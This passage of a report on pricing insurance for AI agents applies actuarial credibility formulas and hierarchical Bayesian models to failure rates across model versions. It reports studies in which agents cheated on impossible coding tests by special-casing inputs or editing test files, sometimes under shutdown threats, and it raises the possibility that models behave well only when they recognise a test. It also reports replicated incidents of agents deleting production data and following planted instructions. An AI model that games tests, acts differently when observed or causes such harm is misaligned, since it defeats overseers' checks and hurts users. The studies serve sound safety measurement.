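Using the predecessor instead of the family mean as the complement raises K from 50,000 to about 171,000 tasks and lowers the new version's weight from 67% to 37%. The expected squared error falls from 133 to 74 because the predecessor is a better guide than the family mean. Morris warns against changing the complement without re-estimating K. In this example, using the predecessor with the old K would give an expected squared error of 102.

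The predecessor is a good choice only if new versions stay close to it, which has to be measured. As a single version, it may also be unusual. For example, using Claude Opus 4.5's rate of weakening review as the complement for Opus 4.6 would have given a starting estimate well below the rate later seen in the public coding logs. A family mean is less sensitive to one unusual release, but it includes versions that may be years out of date.

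The mean of all models draws on the most data, and it may be the only option for a developer's first agent. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case, a newly developed car that no insurer has covered. But a broad average mostly describes the largest members of the group. In Morris's data, the overall mean was about 6% too high for small companies as a group and about 26% too high for medium-sized ones. For AI agents, an average over all use would mainly reflect the most popular models doing ordinary tasks, and could be badly wrong for a firm that lets agents change its production database. Under the American actuarial standard that Baron and colleagues cite, actuaries should check for this, since part of a body of data may not represent the whole.

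Some human workers' error rates are already known, but they may be more useful for comparing places or tasks than as the complement itself. Jang includes human drivers' claims among the sources from which an insurer of self-driving cars could borrow. In the study of 25.3 million miles that Jang cites, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, so the human rate, used directly as the complement, would have been roughly eight to twelve times too high. Jang also used human crash data to judge which cities resemble each other, and a firm could similarly use its staff's past mistakes to see which jobs are the most dangerous to hand to an agent.

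### Interchangeable versions with constant rates

The Bühlmann-Straub model, as van Rijn and colleagues formally state it, assumes that every unit's underlying risk is drawn independently from the same distribution and that each unit's expected rate stays constant over time. New AI model releases make both assumptions harder to justify.

The first assumption, that versions are interchangeable and their release order carries no information, is hard to believe when the developer keeps trying to improve the product. Suppose each release cuts the failure rate by 20%, and five versions have had rates of 40, 32, 25.6, 20.5 and 16.4 per million. The next should have a rate of about 13, but the family mean is 27. The formula also counts the steady decline as random variation between versions, which gives a K of about 306,000 tasks. After 100,000 tasks, the new version's record would get only a quarter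 of the weight, and the estimate would average about 23.5 per million, or 80% too high. If releases were making the agent more dangerous, the estimate would be too low, which is worse for an insurer.

One response is to give more weight to records from the most similar units. Jang tried this with cities, measuring similarity by street layouts, population and past crashes. Four cities were too few to show whether this improved the predictions, and Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve would be needed to detect the benefit over a simpler measure of similarity. Few AI families have twelve versions with usable failure records. Another response is to group versions by family and developer, which requires several levels of pooling.

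The second assumption, a constant rate, can fail even for insurance customers. If each Canadian driver's risk had stayed the same, the weight of 0.046 for one claim-free year would imply about 0.088 for two years and 0.126 for three. Bailey and Simon found only 0.068 and 0.080. Drivers joining and leaving the class explain part of the shortfall, but Bailey and Simon thought a full explanation required either that a driver's risk changes over time or that a few drivers are far more accident-prone than the rest. If risk does change, older years predict the next one less well, and adding them raises credibility less than the formula implies.

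Jang argues that the assumption is roughly valid for human drivers, who change slowly as a population, but that each software release changes a self-driving car's risk abruptly. Treating every release as a new unit accounts for these abrupt changes, but not for changes in tools, users and safeguards while a version is in service. The interviewing agent described earlier changed about as much while a dated release was in service as it did when a new one replaced it.

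Bühlmann noted this gap in 1965. Actuaries had allowed risk to differ between customers, but had nearly always assumed that each customer's risk stayed the same over time. Bichsel was an exception and had modelled risks that changed at random. Bühlmann suggested studying steady trends as well.

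## How closely do new versions resemble old ones?

Old records should count only if new versions fail about as often as old ones. Ozer and colleagues measured this by giving the same tasks to 44 versions from six model families. The versions differed so much that two trials of a new one were as informative as its family's whole history. In another experiment, which recreated real incidents, the choice of model made little difference. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest which parts of an old record a firm can still use.

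### A test that only a cheat could pass

Each agent had to write a small Python function that matched a written specification. Of the five automatic tests supplied with the task, four agreed with the specification and the fifth contradicted it. In one task, the specification called for a palindrome checker, but the fifth test required the answer "no" for "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions required the agent to pass all five tests without changing the test file.

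No honest solution could meet those terms. An honest agent would write a correct function, leave the fifth test failing and tell the user about the contradiction. A cheating agent would add a special case for the one awkward input or edit the test.

Every version attempted 20 such tasks under three conditions: no pressure, a warning that three earlier attempts had failed, and a threat to shut down agents that failed. This gave 60 episodes per version and 2,640 in all. A program scored each episode by checking whether the agent had changed the test file or passed the contradictory test. A human coder reviewed 100 solutions without seeing the program's scores and reached the same result on 97.

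Agents cheated in 64% of episodes. Pressure made little difference, as the rate was 65% without it, 67% after repeated failure and 61% under a shutdown threat. Model version explained 44% of the variation in outcomes, while task and pressure together explained 5%. Differences in skill don't account for this, because the code passed the four valid tests in 98% of honest episodes and 99% of dishonest ones.

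The 64% comes from a situation built to invite cheating, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat in real work. The differences between versions are more useful, because every version faced the same tasks.

### Steady families and sudden jumps

Ozer and colleagues attributed about 12% of the variation to differences between families, 30% to differences between versions of the same family, and 58% to differences within versions. The standard deviation was about 17 percentage points for family averages and about 26 for versions around their family's average.

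| Family | Versions | Lowest and highest cheating rate | Average before July 2026 | Average from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% to 80% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT | 8 | 0% to 100% | 94% | 51% |
| Gemini | 8 | 13% to 100% | 86% | 67% |
| Qwen | 5 | 17% to 68% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 32% to 95% | 70% | 52% |
| Kimi | 6 | 78% to 95% | 85% | 93% |

Kimi is the only family in which any one version's cheating rate would have predicted the others well. Claude's rate looked fairly steady until Claude Sonnet 5, which cheated in 80% of episodes. The next version, Opus 5, cheated in 2%, and the three after it never cheated. GPT's rate fell from 97% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 57% with GPT-6 Sol and 0% with GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek's rate rose from 32% in one version to 95% in the next, R1.

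Some of the models compared here differ in design as well as release date. Opus is larger than Sonnet, and R1 was a reasoning model that followed a different kind of model. A firm that switches from one to the other still faces the whole change, whatever its cause.

Ozer and colleagues tested how well old versions predict new ones by comparing three simple predictions of the cheating rate for each of the 38 versions that had a predecessor in the sample.

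| Prediction | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate of the previous version | 18.3 |
| Family mean | 24.4 |
| Mean of all versions | 27.9 |

The previous version was the best predictor, but its 6.1-point advantage over the family mean could be due to chance (95% interval −0.3 to 12.4). In a similar test on the whole sample, the family mean included versions released after the one being predicted, which no firm could have used on release day. Averaging only the earlier versions in each family gives an error of about 23 points on the same 38 versions, so leaving out the later ones makes little difference.

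The errors varied widely around the average. Seven of the 38 changes were 30 points or more, and they account for over half of the total error from using the predecessor's rate as the prediction. The other 31 averaged about 10 points. The predecessor was a decent guide for most releases but nearly useless for about one in five, and the old cheating rates gave no sign of which releases those would be.

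Even the resemblance between versions in the same family is uncertain. Family explained 31% of the variation in failure rates between versions, more than it usually did when the family labels were shuffled (p = 0.013). Excluding seven versions that Ozer and colleagues had tested a month earlier lowered the share to 25%, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### The break in July 2026

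Within families, the odds of cheating fell by about 71% for each year later a version was released. The average rates did not fall steadily, however, so this trend is a poor basis for predicting the next version. Versions from the first half of 2025 cheated in 73% of episodes on average, followed by 77% and 74% in the next two half-years, and 45% for versions released from July 2026 on.

Among the 28 versions released before July 2026, later ones cheated more, and the odds of cheating nearly tripled each year. Someone who fitted a trend in June would have forecast further increases, shortly before cheating fell sharply in four model families. Ozer and colleagues chose the July cutoff after seeing the data, so it needs testing on later releases.

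The earlier rise might mean that more capable models find more ways to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review of research on models that earn high scores in unintended ways, reports other evidence on this, which is mixed. More capable models cheated more on one benchmark, except in the Claude family, and less on another. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a rise and fall in a different behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 was easier to talk into harmful answers than its predecessors, and Gemma 4 was the hardest of all. That pattern could be noise, since it covers only four generations.

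The fall has at least two possible explanations. Developers may have changed their training after publishing research on this kind of cheating, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The second would make the results misleading, because a model that behaves well only under test could still cheat in real work. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Honest agents in later versions reported the contradiction more often (in 87% of reports, against 55% before July). Developers would want this behaviour, but a model that suspected a test might do the same.

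### How many trials outweigh a family's history?

The variance shares can go straight into the credibility formula. K is the variance within a version divided by the variance between versions, so with the family mean as the complement,

K = 58/30 ≈ 2 episodes.

After two episodes, a new version's own record gets half the weight, because the family mean is as poor a guide as that short record. Using the previous version as the complement also gives a K of about 2, because the mean squared change between consecutive versions is almost the same as the variance around the family mean. The previous version is usually closer than the family mean, but it is occasionally far off, and squaring gives those large errors heavy weight.

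The estimated dishonesty rate for Opus 5 would fall quickly with testing. The six Claude versions before it averaged 68%. If its first two episodes were honest, the estimate would drop to 34%, and after ten honest episodes it would be 11%. After all 60 episodes, one of them dishonest, it would be 3.8%, with more than half of that still due to the earlier versions' record. The 2,220 new episodes cost about $122, or roughly 55 cents for every ten, so a firm has little reason to rely on old versions to estimate this behaviour.

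The estimate of K depends on when it is made. The published rates of the 28 versions released before July 2026 give a K of about 7 episodes, because those versions were more alike than the full set. An analyst working in June would have given old versions over three times as much weight as the full data justify.

The same calculation gives a very different result for rare failures. In the cheating test, the standard deviation between versions of a family was about 0.41 times the mean rate. If rare failures vary by the same proportion, K = 1/(mean rate × 0.41²), so a version needs about six expected failures before its own record gets half the weight.

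| Behaviour | Average rate | Trials for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in the test | 64% of episodes | 2 |
| Severe weakening of review, at the rate in public coding logs | 1.9% of sessions | about 320 |
| Data loss at the firm in the earlier examples | 5 per million tasks | about 1.2 million |

The firm runs 1.2 million tasks in two months, so its new version would reach half the weight on about the day the firm retired it. The difference comes from how much we can learn from one trial. An episode of the cheating test could easily go either way, so each result helps distinguish a version that cheats from one that doesn't. Good and bad versions would both complete nearly every task without data loss, so we learn little from one such result.

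The assumption about proportions may not hold. A rate that averages 64% can't rise above 1.6 times its average, while a rate of five per million could easily double or grow tenfold. If the standard deviation for data loss were equal to its mean, the new version would need only 200,000 tasks, or ten days. A cheating test can't show which figure is right for data loss.

### Rebuilding real incidents

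Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, started from real accidents instead of one invented dilemma. Their system, ROGUE-AI, collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and built 108 offline replications of 96 of them. Each replication recreates the agent's task, its tools and the hazard blamed in the report.

In the replication of the Replit deletion, for example, a user asks the agent to fix a search function during a freeze on changes. The project's tests use the same database as the live site, and running them wipes 1,206 production records, so an agent that tests its repair, as is normal, destroys the data. In a matched control, the tests use a temporary database and nearly everything else stays the same, so if agents cause harm only in the first version, the shared database is the cause.

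AI agents from several developers built the replications and checked one another's work. Ordinary code then checked files, database rows, payments and sent messages to determine whether harm had occurred. Five models ran each condition three times: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-luna. The main runs produced 6,439 finished sessions.

The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Wang and colleagues attribute 75% of the variance in harm rates to differences between replications, 18% to differences between root causes, and 2% to differences between models.

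The results were also repeatable. GPT-5.6-luna ran 15 of the replications another 30 times each. Every replication in which it had previously caused harm produced harm again, and the others never did. Across the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most, harm rates were between 85% and 98%. These rates are high partly because Wang and colleagues picked cases in which that model had already failed in at least two of three runs. They measure how consistently a model repeats a known failure, not how often agents fail in general.

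Changing the environment without changing the model had large effects. On those most-repeated cases, adding a note naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool output cut harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 in 40 sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, every model still caused harm in at least 83% of sessions.

In a replication of the start of the Hugging Face incident, the agents' behavior depended on one line of configuration. Wang and colleagues gave 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 separate tasks, half of them impossible to finish. When the line listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help on it. When that line listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

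### Do the two studies conflict?

In Ozer and colleagues' study, the version explains 44% of the variation and the task almost none. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model explains 2% and the environment nearly all. Much of this contrast comes from what each team chose to vary, because a factor that hardly varies in a study can't explain much of the variation in its results. Ozer and colleagues used 44 versions and 20 tasks that all posed the same dilemma, while Wang and colleagues used five models and 108 situations, from shared databases to malicious plug-ins.

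Four versions have both a cheating rate and an overall harm rate, counting Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Wang and colleagues tested later as a sixth model.

| Version | Cheating in the impossible test | Harm in rebuilt incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 12% |

The first three come from the main ROGUE-AI runs, and all cheated often. If Ozer and colleagues had tested only those three, the version would have explained about 16% of the variation instead of 44%. None of the five main models came out after July 2026, so the ROGUE-AI comparison did not cover the break.

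But the choice of models explains only part of the gap. Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, but it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions. That figure covers only 63 replications, mainly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others. On the same 63, the five main models' rates ranged from 15% to 35%. The change that eliminated cheating in the test came with a much smaller reduction in accidents. This makes sense if cheating is a choice that training can discourage, while many accidents happen because the agent does not notice the danger. Wang and colleagues had an AI judge review 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the agent named the hazard before acting in none of them.

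Tests of older models add evidence that versions matter for accidents too. Of the 51 replications in which none of the five main models caused harm, 23 led to harm when run unchanged with older or weaker models. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make those mistakes. A study with a wider range of versions would have attributed more than 2% to the model.

The 2% also measures only differences in average harm, and two models with the same average can fail in different places. In the Replit replication, the five models wiped the database in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did in 60 repeated runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of six models, also found opposite effects that cancel out in the average. The software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, but one arrangement, which splits a question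 among several model calls, made Claude Opus 4.6 flatter users' opinions more often (by 17 percentage points) and Llama 4 less often (by 19).

Variance shares can change a lot even within one dataset. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) split the variance in coding ability between the model and its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. The model's share was 53% across all 166 runs, but 81% in the subset where each model was run with at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models. An insurer shouldn't assume that a share like 2% or 44% will hold for a different set of models and tasks.

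Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, varied more of these factors at once, with 11 models, five scaffolds and 212 risky coding tasks. They counted a task as harmful if any of four attempts caused harm, and excluded tasks if the agent could not reliably complete the harmless version. Claude Opus 4.8's harm rate was less than half of Opus 4.6's in all four scaffolds that ran both. In Claude Code, for example, the rate fell from 53% to 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 7 to 10 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's. Across the three scaffolds that ran all 11 models, differences between models account for about 97% of the variation in overall harm rates.

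So versions can differ widely in realistic tasks too, and an improvement in one behaviour may not extend to another. Opus 4.8 did much better than Opus 4.6 here, but it still cheated in 70% of Ozer and colleagues' episodes.

How closely a new version resembles the old one also depends on the type of failure. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested code written by 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each. In every family and release, nearly all the working code exposed to the risk of log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries, was insecure. For that flaw, a family's earlier versions are an excellent guide to a new one. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a web page, vulnerability fell to zero in OpenAI's main models but stayed at the maximum in Qwen's. Some newer models also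 brought back flaws that their predecessors had avoided.

### Pooling hazards separately from versions

These results suggest splitting a failure rate into two factors before borrowing anything:

failure rate = hazards met per task × chance of harm per hazard.

The number of hazards depends mostly on the firm's systems and the work it gives its agents. If test suites share a database with the live site, they will still do so after the firm changes models. The chance of harm depends on the model version, the software around it and the kind of hazard.

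Suppose the firm's agent meets a dangerous situation of this kind in 20 of every million tasks and destroys data in a quarter of those situations, giving a failure rate of five per million tasks. If a new version destroys data in 12% of the same situations, the rate falls to 2.4 per million. Moving half of the test suites to temporary databases would halve the failure rate of both versions.

This also lets the firm learn from encounters with the hazard that caused no data loss. Over two months, it would record six data losses but 24 encounters, if its logs can identify them. Five versions would supply about 120 encounters. If the encounters are independent and the firm's systems have stayed the same, that is enough to estimate how often they occur to within about 18%. The records remain useful even if the five versions reacted to the hazard in very different ways.

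Pooling the chance of harm per hazard needs more caution, and how far to pool it depends on the root cause. Wang and colleagues' results by root cause show how much the five models differed.

| Root cause | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered component, such as a plug-in | 49% | 73% |
| High-impact action without a check | 29% | 44% |
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database | 17% | 21% |
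| Instruction planted in outside content | 0% | 28% |

The five models had nearly the same failure rate for wrong targets, the cause closest to the firm's data losses, so an estimate for a new version could start from their average. This finding rests on only ten replications and on models from one period. The average would be a poor starting point for planted instructions, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caused harm and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in more than a quarter of sessions. The models differed even more in how often they cheated on an impossible test, so results from old versions deserve almost no weight once the new one has run a few trials.

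Records should also match on the scaffold, the software around the model. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28% of tasks in a minimal scaffold and 77% in Codex. They think Codex's instructions to keep working until the task is finished can make a model continue when it would otherwise stop. *HarnessRisk* (2026) likewise reports more than fourfold differences between scaffolds for the same model.

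Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well benchmark rankings would hold up in new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored at least 0.93, while rankings of the models inside them scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding more tasks of the same kind would raise the scores for models by at most about 0.1, because the uncertainty came from testing too few scaffolds. An insurer with thousands of sessions from one customer's setup may therefore know much less about the model than about that setup.

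The two factors are somewhat linked, because a version that works for longer, or takes on tasks its predecessor refused, will meet more hazards in the same systems. Before pooling data from different versions, the firm can check for this by comparing how many hazards each version meets per task, which takes far less data than comparing accidents.

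## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model pool experience across model families?

The credibility formula takes its outside estimate from a single source, so an analyst has to choose between a version's family and the mean of all models. A hierarchical Bayesian model uses both by treating each version as a member of a family and each family as a member of the wider population of models, then estimating all their failure rates together. According to Morris, the Bühlmann-Straub weight is the best answer under a simple two-level model of this kind, so the hierarchical model extends the credibility formula.

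### The model line by line

A suitable model for AI agents has three parts:

N ~ Poisson(E × λ)

log λ = μ + family + version + deployment + β × features

family ~ Normal(0, σ_F²), version ~ Normal(0, σ_V²), deployment ~ Normal(0, σ_D²).

The first line is the Poisson model from earlier. N is the number of failures that one version causes in one deployment, E is the exposure and λ is the failure rate.

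The second line writes the logarithm of the rate as a sum, which keeps the rate positive and makes each effect a multiplier. A family effect of 0.5, for example, multiplies the rate by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The overall mean, μ, describes a typical version of a typical family. A deployment is one firm's installation, with its own tools, permissions and tasks. Features are things the analyst can measure, such as whether the agent can write to a production database or how the version scored on a safety test.

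The third line describes how much families, versions and deployments differ. Each effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with an unknown spread, σ. The analyst gives each σ a prior and updates it with the data. If past versions of a family had similar rates, the estimate of σ_V, the spread for versions, will be small, and the estimate for a new version will rely heavily on data from the past ones.

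The hierarchical model can separate the effects of versions from the effects of deployments only if some firms run several versions in the same setup and some versions run at several firms. If a firm changes its permissions every time it changes its AI model, you can't tell from its records which change mattered.

### A worked example

Suppose for now we know that a typical version fails 20 times per million tasks, the family spread is 0.5 and the version spread is 0.8. The variances are then 0.25 and 0.64, about the same ratio as in the cheating test by Ozer and colleagues, where families accounted for 12% of the variation and versions within a family for 30%. Two earlier versions of one family each completed a million tasks in the same deployment, with 40 and 12 failures. The firm wants to predict the next version's failure rate before using it.

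The first step is to see what the two records reveal about the family. On the log scale, they differ from the overall rate by

- ln(40/20) = 0.69
- ln(12/20) = −0.51.

Each figure is a noisy measure of the family effect, because the version has its own effect and its failure count is subject to chance. The variance due to chance is about 1/N on the log scale, so the total variances are

- 0.64 + 1/40 = 0.665
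- 0.64 + 1/12 = 0.723.

The weight on each figure is one divided by its variance, which gives 1.50 and 1.38. The prior for the family effect is centred on zero and has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The estimated family effect is therefore

(1.50 × 0.69 − 1.38 × 0.51) / (4 + 1.50 + 1.38) ≈ 0.05,

with a variance of 1/6.89 = 0.145. The next version has the same family effect but a new version effect, so the variance of its log rate is 0.145 + 0.64 = 0.785. Its median rate is 20 × e^0.05, or about 21 per million. The 95% range extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × √0.785) = 5.7 either way, from about 4 to 119.

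Two simpler methods use the same records. No pooling estimates each version's failure rate from its own record alone, while complete pooling assumes that all versions share one rate.

| Method | First version | Second version | Next version | 95% range for next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 40 | 12 | No estimate | None |
| Complete pooling | 26 | 26 | 26 | 19 to 34 |
| Partial pooling | 39 | 13 | 21 | 4 to 119 |

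Complete pooling gives a precise estimate, but its range contains neither of the two observed rates. Partial pooling barely changes the estimates for the old versions, which have plenty of data, and mainly affects the estimate for the version that has none.

The range is wide, and versions much worse than typical raise the average to about 31 failures per million, above the median of 21. An insurer that charged for only 21 failures per million would lose money over many releases, even if its model were correct.

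Once the new version is in use, its own record soon changes the estimate. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the estimate falls from 21 to about 9 failures per million tasks, with a range of 2 to 30.

The example also assumes the deployment stays the same. For a new customer, an insurer has to add the variance between deployments. With a deployment spread of 0.6, the range widens from 5.7-fold to about eightfold in either direction. A customer's past record can narrow that part of the uncertainty, even when the record comes from retired models, because much of the deployment effect persists when the customer changes models.

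### A floor that more history cannot lower

The 52 failures over two million tasks from the two old versions narrowed the range only from 6.4-fold to 5.7-fold. Adding more versions would help a little, and running the old ones for longer would hardly help at all. Even perfect knowledge of the family would leave the new version's own effect unknown. That effect has a spread of 0.8, so the range can't be narrower than e^(1.96 × 0.8), or 4.8-fold.

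We can also express this limit as the number of failures in the new version's own record that would be as informative as all the history. That number is about one divided by the variance of the prediction on the log scale, because the log of a count of N failures has a variance of about 1/N.

| Older versions in the family | 95% range, either way | Value of the history in failures |
|---|---|---|
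| None | 6.4-fold | 1.1 |
| The two in the example | 5.7-fold | 1.3 |
| Ten with very long records | 5.1-fold | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.8-fold | 1.6 |

Medical statisticians have worked with this limit for years, because they use patients from earlier trials to reduce the number who must receive a placebo in a new one. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, give the general formula. If σ₁² is the variance of a single observation and τ² the variance between trials, unlimited past data are worth at most

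n = σ₁²/τ²

observations in the new trial. For the log of a failure rate, one failure has a variance of about 1, which gives 1/0.64 = 1.6.

In real trials, the discount can be steep. In *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010), 930 past patients from 11 trials that agreed fairly well gave about as much information as 90 new ones. In another case, 363 patients from four less consistent trials were equivalent to about 20. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of a drug for a form of spinal arthritis. Eight earlier trials, with 513 placebo patients, supplied a prior equivalent to 43 patients. With that prior, the new trial needed only six patients on placebo.

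The floor depends on the unexplained part of the spread between versions. If a measured feature, such as a test score, explained three quarters of the variance between versions, the remaining spread would be 0.4 and the floor would fall from 4.8-fold to 2.2-fold. A firm that already has a few long records therefore gains more from finding such a feature than from collecting more old failures.

### Jang's model of Waymo's cars

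Jang's Waymo study, the source of the credibility weights discussed earlier, is the fullest attempt to build such a model for a product whose software keeps changing. It covers 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, which Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator. The regulator's data include every crash regardless of fault, so the rates are roughly ten times higher than liability claim rates.

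Jang's equation closely resembles the one above. The log crash rate is the sum of an overall mean, a city effect, a software-version effect, an effect for each combination of city and version, and the effects of six measured features, such as junction density and the share of driving at night. Cities take the place of model families, except that every version can drive in every city.

#### Were the version effects real?

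Version effects are the most relevant to AI agents, but the data are barely enough to estimate them. The crash reports contain only three version labels. One covers about 99% of the crashes, and the other two together cover about half a dozen crashes. Even the dominant label may include many smaller software updates, so it is almost impossible to compare crash rates before and after a release.

The mileage is a more serious problem. Jang divided Waymo's published total among cities, but the totals don't show how far each version drove. The fitted effects imply that the dominant version crashed about 14 times as often per mile as one of the rare versions and 16 times as often as the other. A version with few crashes may be very safe or may have driven very little, and we can't tell which without its mileage. Jang acknowledges that the public data on versions are thin but considers the main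 version effect well identified, which seems too generous.

The version effect also appears to have distorted the forecasts for new cities. Jang predicted median rates of 0.7 crashes per million miles in Miami, 1.0 in Denver and 1.2 in Boston, though the lowest rate in the four existing cities was 2.9. The formula for a new city includes the overall mean, the features and the city effect, but omits the version effect, which multiplies the rate by about six for the dominant version in the fitted model. Including it would raise the three medians to between 4 and 7, in line with the existing cities. An insurer that used the published medians for cars running the dominant version could charge about a sixth of what it should.

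#### Two sets of credibility weights

Besides the city weights of 0.12 to 0.46 mentioned earlier, Jang derives a weight from the hierarchical model,

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

where N is the city's number of crashes and τ is the spread between cities. With Jang's estimated spread of 0.38, this formula gives much higher weights.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Reported weight | Weight from the formula |
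|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The reported weights come from the separate Bühlmann-Straub calculation described earlier, which allows for the large variation in crash rates within each city. The formula instead assumes Poisson counts, which makes 134 crashes strong evidence. The choice between the two methods has a large effect on prices. For Phoenix, the reported weight gives an estimate of 4.4 crashes per million miles, while the formula gives about 3.0.

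Neither set of weights is clearly right, because some of the variation within cities may be real and some may come from the uncertain mileage. A model for AI agents should include a term for extra variation within a deployment, so that the analyst gets one set of weights instead of two that conflict.

#### Did pooling improve the predictions?

Jang tested the model by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. The score is the log of the probability the model assigned to the actual count, so a score closer to zero is better.

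| Model | Total score over four cities |
|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Independent city effects | −28.2 |
| City effects linked by human crash rates | −29.6 |
| City effects linked by a learned measure of similarity | −30.2 |
| City effects linked by raw features | −30.2 |

In Jang's test, partial pooling beats complete pooling, which uses a single rate for all cities. Jang concludes that partial pooling decisively beats no pooling, but the test can't evaluate no pooling because a left-out city has no record of its own.

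The single-rate model scored poorly mainly because of Phoenix. The other three cities averaged 7.4 crashes per million miles, so a single rate predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but there were only 134. The other models scored better largely because they allow crash rates to differ between cities, which widens their predictions. This supports using a hierarchical model for a new AI version, but mainly to avoid false confidence.

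The study's main innovation is its learned similarity measure. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and trained a neural network on their roads, population and past crashes, so that areas where human drivers crash at similar rates would come out as similar. Each city's average across its areas then determined how much it borrowed from the other cities. A kernel, a function that turns the distance between two cities into a similarity score from 0 to 1, gave Phoenix and Austin a score of 0.91, even though they had the lowest and highest crash rates of the four, which differed by a factor of 3.5. Cities that are similar for human drivers may not be similar for Waymo's software.

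Independent city effects scored best, although the order of the four pooled models changed when Jang repeated the computation. The estimate that about twelve cities would be enough to show the learned measure's benefit comes from simulated data in which city effects do follow that measure, so it is not evidence that real city effects follow it. Jang also found that more crashes per city would not solve the problem, because the main source of noise is having only four cities.

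### When there are few groups

A hierarchical model has to estimate the spread between groups from the groups it has, and four cities or two versions provide little information about it. The result then depends largely on the prior for the spread.

In Jang's study, the prior for the spread between cities had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. After 648 crashes, the estimate was 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the data added almost no information about the spread. One reason is that six measured features can reproduce almost any four city rates, which leaves little for the city effects to explain.

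The choice of that prior therefore mattered. Jang began with a common default, a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 1. The statistics blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) recommends the same one. With this prior, the ranges for new cities covered several orders of magnitude, so Jang halved the scale to 0.5. Röver and colleagues' tables show the effect of the scale before any data arrive. With a scale of 1, a new group's rate could be about nine times higher or lower than typical, and with a scale of 0.5, about three times.

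The worked example is just as sensitive. It treated the version spread as known to be 0.8, but a firm with two past versions would have to estimate it. With the same data and all else equal, a half-normal prior on the spread with a scale of 0.5 gives a range of roughly fourfold either way for the next version, while a scale of 1 gives roughly eightfold.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, demonstrated the problem with data on coaching for a university admissions test. With results from eight schools, a flat prior, which weights all values equally, gave a sensible estimate of how much the effect of coaching varied between schools. With only three of the schools, the same prior gave substantial probability to spreads of more than 100 points, which are implausible on that test. With one or two groups, a flat prior leads to an infinite spread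 and no pooling.

The difficulty remains without a prior. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) notes that maximum likelihood, the usual alternative, and the method of moments can both estimate a spread of zero when there are very few groups. A spread of zero means complete pooling, which is a more dangerous mistake for an insurer than overestimating the spread. Röver and colleagues regard overestimation as the less harmful error because it leaves each group closer to its own record.

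When there are fewer than about five groups, Gelman recommends a prior that rules out absurd values. He also considers it reasonable to revise a prior that gives senseless results. Jang's revision fits that advice, but the narrower ranges come from Jang's judgement rather than from Waymo's crashes. Anyone who uses such ranges should also see the results under the wider prior.

The spread is easier to judge when expressed as a ratio between failure rates. By Röver and colleagues' rule, the logs of two randomly chosen rates typically differ by 0.95 times the spread, so a spread of 0.8 means that the failure rates of two versions in one family typically differ by a factor of about 2.1. An engineer who has worked with several versions may be able to say whether that is plausible, at least for failures common enough to notice.

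Medical researchers have a better solution because they have measured the spread in large collections of past reviews and can use the results as a prior. Nothing comparable exists for AI failures. Researchers could start by measuring many common misbehaviours across dozens of versions, as Ozer and colleagues did for one, and using the typical spread as a prior for rarer harms. This assumes that rare harms vary about as much as common ones, which nobody has shown.

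### Families that copy one another

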